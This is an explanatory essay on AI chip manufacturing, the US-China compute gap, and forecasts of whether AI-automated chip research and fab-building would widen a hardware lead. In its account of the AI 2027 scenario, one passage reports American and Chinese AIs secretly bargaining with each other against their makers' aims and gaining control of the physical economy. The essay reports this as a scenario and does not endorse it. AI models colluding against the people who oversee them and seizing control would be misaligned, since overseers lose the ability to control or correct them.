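# Automated research on chip design and manufacturing, and whether it would widen a lead in AI hardware

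## AI chips, the compute gap and the claim that automated research will widen it

AI chips are processors that do huge numbers of simple arithmetic operations in parallel, which is most of the work of training or running an AI model. Compute is the computing power available for that work, and people measure it in operations per second, chips or gigawatts of data centre capacity. The United States has several times as much compute as China, which is second, and American companies have the strongest AI models.

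Some forecasters expect this lead in hardware to compound. The leader, meaning the country, bloc or company with more compute and better AI, would use its AI to design better chips, improve the factories that make them and eventually direct the robots that build more factories. The new chips would be used to train better AI, which would improve the chips again. The laggard would then fall further behind every year.

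Such forecasts combine three loops. In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms and training methods that produce better AI. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research that makes each chip better. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run more chip factories, known as fabs. The bolder forecasts assume AGI, which here means AI able to do the cognitive work that people do at a competitive cost.

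The best measurements so far concern software. METR, an outside evaluator with access to internal data, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, mostly thanks to AI. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the multiple ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), records no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research at Google, where AI has taken over some components but people remain involved. A month later, the head of Google's AI laboratory called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities,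 according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

A company can run new algorithms on machines it already has, but new chips have to be manufactured. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) concluded in May that chip production became a binding constraint on the growth of compute in 2026, because new manufacturing capacity takes years to build.

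### How an AI chip comes into being

Engineers at a firm such as Nvidia first describe what the circuits should do, using a language much like a programming language. Software turns the description into a layout of billions of transistors and the wires between them. A large part of the project then goes into simulation, since a mistake that makes it through to manufacturing can delay the chip by months. Finally, the designers send the finished layout to the manufacturer, a step called tape-out.

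A mask shop uses the layout to make masks, plates that each carry the pattern for one layer of the chip. An advanced processor needs several dozen. Lithography transfers these patterns to a wafer, a disc of silicon thirty centimetres across. A machine projects a shrunken image of the mask onto a light-sensitive coating, and the wavelength of the light limits how fine the lines can be. EUV lithography uses extreme ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and prints the finest patterns. Only ASML of the Netherlands sells the machines. The older DUV lithography uses deep ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of 193 nanometres for demanding layers. A fab can print finer patterns with DUV by exposing the same layer several times, but every extra pass takes machine time and money and adds another chance of error.

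Between exposures, other machines etch the pattern into the wafer, lay down films of metal or insulator, implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts, polish the surface and measure the result. Making all the layers takes a thousand steps or more, and a wafer can spend three months in the fab.

Yield is the share of manufactured chips that work. It falls steeply with size, because a single defect can ruin a die, the piece of silicon that holds one circuit. If defects land at random with density D per square centimetre, a die of area A has none with probability e^(−A·D). Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, went from two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each to two of about 400 for its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, thinks this was probably to improve yield. With an assumed 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 26 percent of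 the larger dies would work, compared with 45 percent of the smaller ones.

Logic dies do the computing, but they sit idle unless data reaches them fast enough. AI chips therefore carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies placed beside the processor. HBM has become the most expensive component. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, HBM's share of component costs rose from roughly half at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds by the end of 2025, as designers put more memory on each chip. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, compared with 141 in the older H200.

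Packaging places logic and memory on an interposer, usually a slice of silicon with dense copper wiring, whose thousands of short connections carry far more data than a circuit board could. A single logic die cannot grow much beyond 850 square millimetres, so designers now put several in one package. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, joins two large dies with eight stacks of HBM. Assemblers mount the packages in servers, and a data centre operator installs them, supplies power and cooling, and links thousands of chips into a cluster.

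| Step | Main firms | Home country |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Amazon, Google with Broadcom | United States |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | United States, Germany |
| Masks | TSMC, with blank plates from Hoya and AGC | Taiwan, Japan |
| EUV machines | ASML, with optics from Zeiss | Netherlands, Germany |
| Other process machines | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan |
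| Logic manufacturing | TSMC | Taiwan |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron | Taiwan |
| Data centres | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | United States |

TSMC's most advanced fabs are mainly in Taiwan, with newer ones in Arizona. The lead in AI hardware therefore belongs more to an alliance than to a single country. China has its own, weaker supply chain, in which Huawei designs the chips, SMIC makes the logic dies without EUV machines, and CXMT supplies memory.

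### How large the American lead is

Chips differ too much in speed for a simple count to be a good measure of computing power, so Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 processors, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit measures only peak arithmetic speed. Huawei's chips probably deliver less in practice than their rating implies, because Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's.

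Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The five largest American owners had over 70 percent, and Google alone had about a quarter, or roughly 5 million H100-equivalents. The Chinese figure includes the Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that mainland Chinese customers bought openly. It excludes smuggled chips and the capacity that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, which US export rules generally allow.

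Counting by location gives China about twice that share. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an October 2026 estimate, based on customs records and domestic production data, that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself.

Smuggling probably explains part of the difference. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of all the compute there. Google's holdings imply a world total of around 20 million, so including the median estimate would raise China's share from just over 5 percent to 8 or 9 percent. Customs records can reveal some of the smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of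 server exports to China. American companies also own data centres in third countries, which count toward the American total if compute is assigned by owner but not if it is assigned by location.

*Compute Forecast*, part of the Europe 2031 forecasting project, puts China's share at around 11 percent when measured in gigawatts of electric power, based on Epoch AI's ownership data. Many of the chips in Chinese hands are Huawei's, or models that Nvidia weakened to satisfy export rules, and they presumably do less arithmetic per watt.

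The gap looks widest when measured by annual output. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million chips in 2026, worth 23 million H100-equivalents, and Huawei to produce 1.5 million chips, worth 880,000. Huawei's output is under 4 percent of Nvidia's on these figures, and only 6 percent at the ends of the confidence intervals most favourable to Huawei. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes a much wider gap, in which even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's. Starting from Epoch AI's figures for 2026, that could hold only if Nvidia's output grew about eightfold in a year. Epoch AI's estimate, which traces each of Huawei's sources of memory, seems more reliable.

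Comparing Nvidia with Huawei is still only a rough guide to the gap between the United States and China. Nvidia makes up only part of the American side. Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is more than twice what Huawei will make all year. Chinese buyers also obtain foreign chips, so the gap in new production overstates the gap in the computing power available to each country.

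Estimates that add up individual data centres are biased differently. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat such totals for China as lower bounds, because they include only verified systems and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. The gap between the largest known sites is still wide. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data centre.

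Ownership of AI compute also doesn't reliably show who uses it or for what. According to Epoch AI's list of record-holding sites, SpaceXAI owns the Colossus 1 data centre, but Anthropic uses it. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI developers probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. Google and Meta, for example, run advertising and recommendation systems on theirs. A feedback loop in AI research can therefore draw immediately on only part of a country's compute.

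### How fast the supply of chips grows

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. The rate was about sixfold in 2023, during the rush that followed ChatGPT. Growth may have slowed slightly more since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and the apparent slowdown could reflect a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia has begun to ship its new Rubin chips but had booked no sales of them by the end of its fiscal quarter in July.

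Those figures describe added capacity. Total capacity grew 2.6-fold over the latest year Epoch AI measured. The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, on an index that also accounts for memory and the links between chips. Measures of peak arithmetic performance can therefore understate what newer hardware adds for a particular use.

Total computing power grows when companies make more chips or make each one faster. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the number of Google's chips that Broadcom shipped rose by about 65 percent and their combined computing power doubled, so the average chip shipped was about a fifth faster. AI that improved chip designs would increase the speed of each chip, while robots that built fabs would increase the number of chips made.

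OpenAI and Anthropic have so far increased their computing power faster than the world's supply has grown by taking a larger share of it, but that share cannot rise forever. Epoch AI argues that within a few years the top laboratories may hold so much of the total that their growth will depend on how fast the industry can produce chips. Capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

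### Difference, ratio and lag

There are three common ways to measure a lead in AI compute. The absolute difference between Nvidia's 2026 output and Huawei's is about 22 million H100-equivalents, in Nvidia's favor. The compute ratio is the leader's compute divided by the laggard's, here about 26. The time lag is how long the laggard needs to reach the leader's current level. If the ratio is R and the laggard multiplies its compute by g each year, the lag in years is ln R / ln g. Huawei would match Nvidia's 2026 output in about 3.6 years if its own output grew 2.5-fold a year, and in about eight years if it grew 1.5-fold.

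If both companies grow 2.5-fold a year, the ratio stays at 26 and the lag at 3.6 years, but the difference grows from 22 million to 55 million in twelve months. On a graph with a linear scale, the gap therefore widens rapidly, even though the laggard is still 3.6 years behind.

The absolute gap and the ratio can also move in opposite directions. Huawei made about 800,000 AI chips in 2025, while Nvidia sold 4.5 million. Epoch AI's figures for 2026 are 1.5 million for Huawei and 5.9 million for Nvidia. Nvidia's lead in number of chips therefore grew from 3.7 million to 4.4 million, while the ratio of its chips to Huawei's fell from 5.6 to 3.9.

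In single-chip speed, Nvidia's lead over Huawei is growing as a ratio but not in years. The Ascend 950 delivers roughly half the performance of the H100, which puts Huawei about four years behind. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030, but it also expects the on-paper ratio between their chips to rise from about 7 in 2026 to about 17.5 in 2027. A forecast that the lead will widen can therefore be correct for the ratio but not for the lag. The ratio matters most where the two sides use their compute directly against each other, as in cyber attack and defence. A larger ratio need not delay the date at which the laggard can train a model as capable as the leader's present one.

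## Scenarios in which AI improves chips and builds chip factories

Better AI could speed up hardware work, but the leader benefits only if the new chips arrive before something else has settled the contest. Published scenarios differ considerably on that timing. The idea they share goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so each generation would produce a cleverer one. He called this an intelligence explosion. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, divides it into feedback loops in software, chip technology and chip production. The paper was published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI.

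### What each loop automates and how long it takes

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Delay before the gain feeds back |
|---|---|---|
| Software | All research and engineering at AI companies | About three months to train a new model, less to refine an existing one |
| Chip technology | All research and design at firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Months to bring a new technology into fabs, then many months to print a stock of chips |
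| Chip production | All labour in building and running fabs, including mining and transport | Years to build a fab |

The full chip production loop requires robots that can do everything from mining raw materials to operating the finished fab.

Delays vary a lot within each loop. A fab can often start printing a new Nvidia design immediately on its existing lines. If ASML's researchers find a way to improve EUV lithography, no one benefits until ASML builds the new machines and chipmakers install them. Advances in basic materials science take even longer to bring gains.

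Davidson and his colleagues doubt that the slowest parts will hold back the rest. They argue that AI will automate the quick parts first, and that the resulting stronger AI will shorten the other delays. They also think that slow parts such as materials science contribute only a little of the total progress. Their examples of this second point come from software and chip technology, and the point seems weaker for production. Robots might build the shell of a fab in weeks, but the fab could not make chips without its lithography machines.

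They expect AI to automate software first, then chip technology, then chip production. Software research happens entirely on computers, and AI companies can observe their own staff and generate the training data they need. Chip research also counts as desk work under Forethought's definition, but much of the know-how passes from master to apprentice inside firms that don't develop AI. Its tasks are more varied, and a computer can't easily grade the results because the experiments are physical. Production comes last because it needs advanced robots, and robotics has advanced relatively slowly compared with other branches of AI.

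A company in a hurry will also spend first on whatever pays back soonest, which favors software over chips. Even if AI took over chip research and software research at the same time, software could drive most of the progress before the first new chips arrived.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* gives a further reason to expect the physical loop to run slower. AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less and AI chips double in performance per dollar about every two years, while robots probably take one to four years to double. So far the evidence covers only the first step in the sequence, because the faster progress METR found at Anthropic was in software.

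### How much room each loop has

Forethought uses effective compute, which counts hardware and software together, to measure the room for improvement. For example, an algorithm that reaches the same result with half the operations doubles effective compute. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold, or one order of magnitude, a year. Before reaching physical limits, software could add about 12 orders of magnitude, chip technology about 6 and chip production about 5.

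The software figure assumes that developers will first match top human experts with a training run of 10^29 operations. A person learns with about 10^24, so AI would have to improve by five orders of magnitude to learn as efficiently as a human. Davidson and his colleagues estimate that algorithms could then surpass the brain by another seven. Those seven make up more than half of the total but have the least evidence behind them, and the estimate is, by their own account, very uncertain. The first five are also uncertain, and would drop to four if a run of 10^28 operations were enough.

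For chips, they expect gains of about two orders of magnitude from the current type of technology, and about six in total if engineers approach Landauer's limit. This limit is the least energy a computer must use to erase one bit of information, roughly 3 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, might go further.

Energy limits production. The industry could make and run about 100,000 times as many chips using power captured on Earth. Collecting all the sun's output from space would multiply that by another billion.

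All these ceilings are far away. Reaching the Earth-bound limit on production would require hundreds of times as much electricity as the world now generates. If chips keep doubling in performance per dollar every two years, the roughly 100-fold improvement available without a new kind of technology will take about 13 years. The ceilings affect the forecasts because a higher ceiling gives a loop more time to accelerate. The leader and the laggard face the same ceilings, so a leader that reached one would stop pulling ahead in that respect.

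### Gradual, bumpy and rapid explosions

Forethought combines the loops in three scenarios. In the gradual one, AI continues to improve at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 until robots and new fabs start to make a difference, because better software and better chips together are not enough to accelerate progress. The doubling time eventually falls to months or less. This acceleration depends on building hardware, so an early lead in software could fade during the years of construction, and the laggard could use those years to build its own fabs.

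In the bumpy scenario, software progress is rapid at first but slows after about three orders of magnitude. That equals three years of progress at the recent rate, or roughly the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The hardware loops drive progress later, somewhat slowly at first. Whether hardware decides the outcome depends on whether the leader's better models give it a lasting advantage in the meantime. If they don't, the leader has to wait for new chips like everyone else.

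In the rapid scenario, software improves by six orders of magnitude or more within months. The resulting AI shortens the delays in chip technology and chip production so much that both loops are running fast before the software gains tail off. Hardware grows fastest in this scenario but probably has the least effect on who is ahead, since the leader would have gained the equivalent of six years or more from software alone. The scenario's weak point is its claim that better software would greatly shorten the time needed to print chips and build fabs, which Davidson and his colleagues assume more than they demonstrate.

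They note that strategists have paid little attention to the gradual and bumpy scenarios, in which significantly superhuman AI arrives only after long delays and industrial expansion. They also expect more countries, including China, to be involved in the production loop than in the software loop.

### Forecasts that fix the supply of chips in advance

In *AI 2027*, the best-known scenario of this kind, the hardware loops play little part until the contest between a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is over. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario in April 2025. By June 2027 in the story, OpenBrain's AI has made its research on algorithms ten times as fast, but compute still grows at its normal speed. Since algorithms and compute had each contributed about half of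 AI progress, overall progress becomes only about five times as fast.

The supply figures come from Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), a supplement to AI 2027 that shares its title with the later Europe 2031 forecast. Dean expected chips to become 1.35 times as efficient each year for a given area of silicon, and the industry to produce 1.65 times as much chip area. He based the second rate on capacity for advanced packaging and HBM, which he expected to double each year, but lowered it because each generation is harder to manufacture. Multiplied together, the two rates imply that the world's stock of AI compute would grow about 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027.

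Dean did include some automated chip research. He expected AI companies to use AI to help design specialised chips in 2027, making the average new chip 2.4 times as efficient as the H100, compared with 2.2 times on the old trend. He forecast that 60 million H100-equivalents would be produced that year. The 9 percent efficiency gain accounts for about 5 million of them, or a twentieth of the world's stock by December. He kept the effect small because efficiency gains were becoming harder to find and because he expected companies to direct most of their automated research elsewhere.

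His forecast also has supply growth slowing just as the scenario's AI becomes superintelligent. Until 2027, AI chips can take over production lines that TSMC built for other customers. After that, the supply of wafers limits production, and growth in chip production falls from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year. With efficiency still improving at the old rate, total output would grow only about 1.7-fold a year.

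The early part of Dean's forecast has been close, though a little low. He expected a world stock of 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's ownership data imply around 20 million. For 2026 he projected production of 25 million, while Epoch AI expects 23 million from Nvidia alone. Supply has exceeded a forecast that gave AI-designed chips almost no role before 2027, which suggests that heavy spending can raise output quickly without a hardware loop.

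A forum post, *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, criticises the supplement for almost ignoring Chinese production. The post argues that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which joins hundreds of chips with very fast connections, could in principle rival Nvidia's systems within one to three years if cost is ignored. The criticism of the method is fair, because Dean built his production estimate mainly on TSMC and SK Hynix and dealt with China when he divided up the world's chips, holding its share at around 12 percent. The omission has made little difference to the world total so far, because Huawei's output is under 4 percent of Nvidia's, but a forecast of the gap over ten years would need a separate estimate of Chinese production.

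Europe 2031 draws heavily on the same forecasters for its compute figures. It takes a newer projection of 300 gigawatts of AI compute by 2030, which it describes as independent of any prediction about AI progress, and extends it to 373 gigawatts in 2031. The extension follows a logistic curve, whose growth rate falls over time, whereas an accelerating hardware loop would make the growth rate rise.

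In the same forecast, analysts assume there will be about 700 EUV machines by 2031. These could in theory print chips for another 780 to 870 gigawatts from 2026 onwards, more than twice the projected total. Memory, packaging and other bottlenecks account for part of the difference, so AI research that relieved them could raise output considerably without new fabs or extra lithography machines.

### A contest that ends before the robots arrive

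With supply fixed, the gap in *AI 2027* depends on who already owns the chips. In August 2027, OpenBrain has 20 percent of the world's compute, all American companies together have 70 percent, and China has 10 percent. DeepCent has stolen one of OpenBrain's models but still advances at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has less compute. It is two months behind in August and three months behind in November. The lag grows even though China's share of chips has hardly changed, because OpenBrain's larger stock lets it run more AI researchers and more experiments.

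In this story, the quickest way for OpenBrain to get more compute is to take it from other companies. The White House considers seizing the data centres of OpenBrain's American competitors, which would raise its share of world compute from 20 to 50 percent. No chip designer or builder could add nearly that much in the time available. AI surpasses the best human AI researchers in August 2027 and the best humans at every cognitive task in December. A wafer can spend three months in the fab, so a chip whose design was ready in August would leave the fab at about the time the race for superintelligence ended, and it would still need to be packaged and installed.

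In AI 2027, robots and new factories appear only in 2028. In the ending where the race continues, the US and China both set up special economic zones in which AI plans production and governments waive most regulation. The first workers are people, whom OpenBrain's AI instructs through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month, and most of the new capacity is used to build more capacity. Forethought's industrial explosion also begins with human labour directed by AI, so an AI leader could start to expand chip production before it had capable robots.

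Both countries use this build-out to arm themselves, but it doesn't settle the contest between them. In 2029 they agree to replace their AIs with a joint successor. The agreement is really a bargain between the American and Chinese AIs, neither of which shares its makers' aims. Hardware gives the AIs control of the physical economy, but the software race had determined much earlier which AI would be strongest.

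### Later models leave more for hardware to do

The forecasters have since become less confident that software alone can produce such a fast finish. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) simulates how quickly AI automates and accelerates AI research, with an emphasis on research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. If taste were the only thing improving after full automation, each doubling of research speed would take 20 percent longer than the last in the median case. In the model behind *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 30 percent less time than the last. Successive doublings still get faster in 38 percent of the new simulations.

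Some of the new runs reach superintelligence within months. In others the explosion stalls and AI needs more compute to improve further, much as in Forethought's bumpy scenario. The model treats growth in compute as an outside projection, so AI that designs better chips or builds more fabs does not change that growth.

Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, corrected for this by judgement. With his settings, the model gives a 26 percent chance that superintelligence follows within a year of the full automation of coding, and a 43 percent chance that it follows within three years. He raised these to 30 and 60 percent, mainly because AI would also speed up chip research, chip production and the wider economy, and because researchers could move to work that needs less compute. He attributed the larger three-year increase to hardware and the economy in particular. These adjustments are one forecaster's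 intuitions, but they fit the delays in the Forethought scheme, where new hardware can do little within a year and a good deal within three.

The new model also put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one. A later date gives companies more time to accumulate chips by ordinary means. Kokotajlo suggests that a late explosion could therefore be extremely fast, since the AI would have a vast stock of compute from the first day. In that case the leader's advantage would come from what it had already built, and the hardware loops might again start too late to matter.

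### Money and treaties as limits on supply

Better AI can also increase chip production by attracting investment, even without automated engineers. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, described this route in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, growing AI revenue draws many trillions of dollars into chips, data centres and power before the end of the decade, and American electricity production rises by tens of percent. Each new model needs a giant cluster, and later models also need giant power plants and eventually new fabs.

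In this account, AI progress increases chip supply through revenue and investment. Aschenbrenner presents this as a race to mobilise American industry. On that view, the gap with China would depend on how much each country can finance and build, and the leader's better models would help mainly by earning more money. This is also the feedback with the most evidence so far, since capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year.

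The AI Futures Project offers its 2026 scenario, *AI 2040*, as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without government action, but the United States and China agree to delay it until 2040 and let each other check where their chips are. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, auditors in the chip factories make sure that new chips go to monitored data centres, and the United States can be confident that it can inspect at least 98.5 percent of China's chips.

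World output still rises about 200-fold during the 2030s, equivalent to doubling every 16 months, even though the governments have negotiated severe limits on AI progress and robot production. This growth makes the treaty harder to police, because ordinary consumer chips could become plentiful enough to train dangerous AI. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that if production of consumer hardware were heading for about twice its present level, the plan calls for tradable quotas, chips redesigned so that they can't train AI, or both.

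The treaty reverses the usual relation between the loops. In a forum discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan, one reader pointed out that AI progress in the scenario comes mostly from additional compute, because the two governments deliberately hold back better algorithms. This reliance on hardware would be by agreement, and neither country could easily turn a faster chip industry into a secret lead. Another participant preferred to restrict compute and let algorithms improve at the resulting slower pace, which he thought could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. That policy would largely shut down both hardware loops, and the chips each country already owned would remain important for longer.

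## When faster hardware progress widens a compute gap

If both sides multiply their compute by the same factor each year, the ratio between them stays the same, whether that factor is 2.5 or 10. AI widens the ratio only if it makes the leader's compute grow faster than the laggard's, at least for a while.

### The same lag at a faster growth rate

A compute gap can widen simply because the leader speeds up first. If a laggard follows exactly the same path as the leader two years later, its compute today equals the leader's compute two years ago, so the ratio between them equals the leader's growth over those two years. If the leader's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, about the rate Epoch AI finds for sales of AI computing power, the ratio is 2.5² = 6.25. If it grows fourfold a year, the ratio is 4² = 16, even though the laggard is still two years behind.

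If the leader moves from the slower rate to the faster one, the ratio reaches 10 after one year and 16 after two. The laggard then speeds up as well, and the ratio stops rising. If both had sped up on the same day, the ratio would have stayed at 6.25 and the lag would have shrunk from 2 years to 1.3, because the laggard would need less time to reach the leader's current level.

Whether the ratio rises therefore depends largely on what sets off the acceleration. If each side has to reach a certain level of AI or chip technology on its own, the leader gets there first and the ratio rises. If better AI or better chips go on sale to everyone at once, the ratio needn't change.

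At present rates of growth, the leader has only 1.26 times as much compute as a rival three months behind. If compute doubled every three months, the leader would have twice as much. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) similarly suggests that self-improving AI would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely by widening the capability gap between the leading system and a rival a few months behind.

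### Growth that speeds up with size

Under superexponential growth the growth rate itself rises, so whoever is ahead may also grow faster. Tom Davidson uses a simple equation for this in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025):

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k × Y0 × t)

Y0 is a country's initial output and k is a constant. The equation solves dY/dt = kY², so the growth rate at any moment is k times current output, and a country with twice the output has twice the growth rate. Davidson applied this to whole economies, but the arithmetic is the same for compute.

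Suppose the leader starts with 2 units, the laggard starts with 1, and k is 0.1. The leader initially grows at 20 percent a year and the laggard at 10 percent. After four years, the leader has 2 / (1 − 0.8) = 10 units and the laggard has 1 / (1 − 0.4) = 1.67.

| Year | Leader | Laggard | Ratio | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 3.33 | 1.25 | 2.7 | 5 |
| 4 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 | 5 |
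| 4.5 | 20 | 1.82 | 11 | 5 |

The ratio triples in four years, but the lag stays the same. The laggard reaches 2 units in year 5 and 10 units in year 9, both exactly five years after the leader did. It follows the same growth path as the leader, and the ratio rises only because the leader gains more each year than the year before.

Davidson's model treats each country as self-contained, and he thinks trade and especially copying could stop the leader from pulling away. He also notes that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate economic growth significantly.

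The formula gives the leader infinite compute in year 5, so it must stop describing reality some time before then. Ord traces the problem to the assumption that improvement is continuous. In practice it comes in steps, because someone has to train the next model or manufacture the next chip before it can contribute. He calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time. If this can't fall below some minimum, growth can still be superexponential, but compute never becomes infinite by a particular date.

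A fixed delay postpones the widening of the gap but doesn't prevent it. If both sides in the example have to wait a year for each round of growth, the leader has 5.4 units after four years and the laggard has 1.6, a ratio of 3.4 instead of 6. By year 8, the ratio is about 55.

A toy model that Ord takes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff shows how a minimum generation time limits the acceleration of chip speed. Suppose AI does all the research needed to double the speed of computers. The first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on, and speed becomes infinite after four years. But if no doubling can take less than the three months that a wafer may spend in the fab, the acceleration ends after three and a half years and speed then grows 16-fold a year. The leader's advantage in chip speed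 over a rival two years behind on the same path would rise from 2-fold to 256-fold and then stay there.

These numbers are unrealistic because they don't account for money, physical limits or the growing difficulty of research. Still, they show that a minimum manufacturing time eventually turns accelerating growth into ordinary exponential growth, and then the ratio stops rising.

### Returns to chip research

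Whether hardware progress would accelerate depends on two opposing effects. Better chips can run more AI researchers, but each improvement also makes the next one harder to find. Economists describe research with what they call an idea production function:

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, S is the number of researchers and α is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much additional researchers help, and is below one if they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder research becomes as technology advances. If the number of researchers grows at a steady rate, technology eventually grows at λ/β times that rate.

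This ratio, λ/β, measures the returns to research, or how many times output doubles when research input doubles. Forecasters usually call it r. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) count input cumulatively, so 200 people working for a year provide twice as much as 100 people. They give human population as an old example of accelerating growth. The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, but 40 years to double from 3.2 billion.

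Once AI does all the research, S is no longer independent of A. Chips that are twice as fast can run twice as many AI researchers, so S rises in proportion to A. Substituting A for S gives:

growth rate of A = α × A^(λ − β)

Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, or equivalently, if r is greater than one. If r equals one, growth is exponential. If r is below one, progress slows even if every researcher is automated.

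The best historical evidence on r for hardware comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They studied Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. They measured research effort by dividing the R&D spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers by the wages of skilled workers. Between 1971 and 2014, effort rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, while transistor density doubled about 21 times. Each doubling of research effort therefore went with about five doublings of density, which makes β about 0.2 if λ is one.

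Performance per dollar matters more than density to a company buying compute. Forethought also estimates about five doublings for performance per dollar, counting all the inputs to hardware research.

Ideas for improving chips have become harder to find, and keeping Moore's law going took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. But that effort produced an enormous improvement. Of the industries for which Bloom and colleagues estimated β, chips have had by far the highest returns to research. For the American economy as a whole, they put β above 3, so doubling research input produces only about a third of a doubling in productivity.

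The figure of five depends on whose research counts. Counting only the share of each firm's spending that its patents tie to semiconductors gives an 8-fold rise in effort and a return of about seven. A broader measure gives a return of about 4.6, and Intel's spending alone gives about 2.6. All of these are well above one. A more serious concern is that the data end in 2014 and the estimates rest on the assumption that density kept doubling every two years until then. If progress has since become harder, the return today is lower.

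Even if returns are high, the speed of the acceleration is also uncertain, because historical growth rates determine λ/β but not λ and β separately. If λ is 1, β is 0.2, and the first doubling after full automation takes two years, the next takes 1.15 years, the one after that takes eight months, and the formula goes to infinity after 4.7 years. If λ is instead 0.25 and β is 0.05, the return is still five, but each doubling takes only 13 percent less time than the last, and the formula takes more than 15 years to go to infinity.

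Bloom and colleagues assumed λ was one, partly because there is no consensus on its value. They also acknowledged that duplication could matter more if someone tried to double research in a single year. Automation might do that, so the slower case deserves some weight.

### AI that can think faster than it can experiment

The historical return covers everything that research budgets pay for, including engineers, laboratories, machines and test wafers. AI could quickly multiply the amount of thinking, but someone would still have to build the equipment and run the experiments.

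Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill adjust for this by assuming that thinking makes up 60 percent of the inputs to hardware research. Doubling only the thinking then counts as 0.6 of a doubling of research, and r falls from five to three. They then double r to six because better chips also let companies train more capable models, so AI researchers become better as well as more numerous. Finally, they reduce r to about four because the easiest improvements have already been made, and somewhat further because experts believe the current type of chip is approaching its limits.

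The doubling is the least certain step in this calculation, because it assumes that extra training makes AI correspondingly better at chip research. Without the doubling, the same proportional reduction for ideas getting harder to find would leave r at about two, which is still enough for acceleration.

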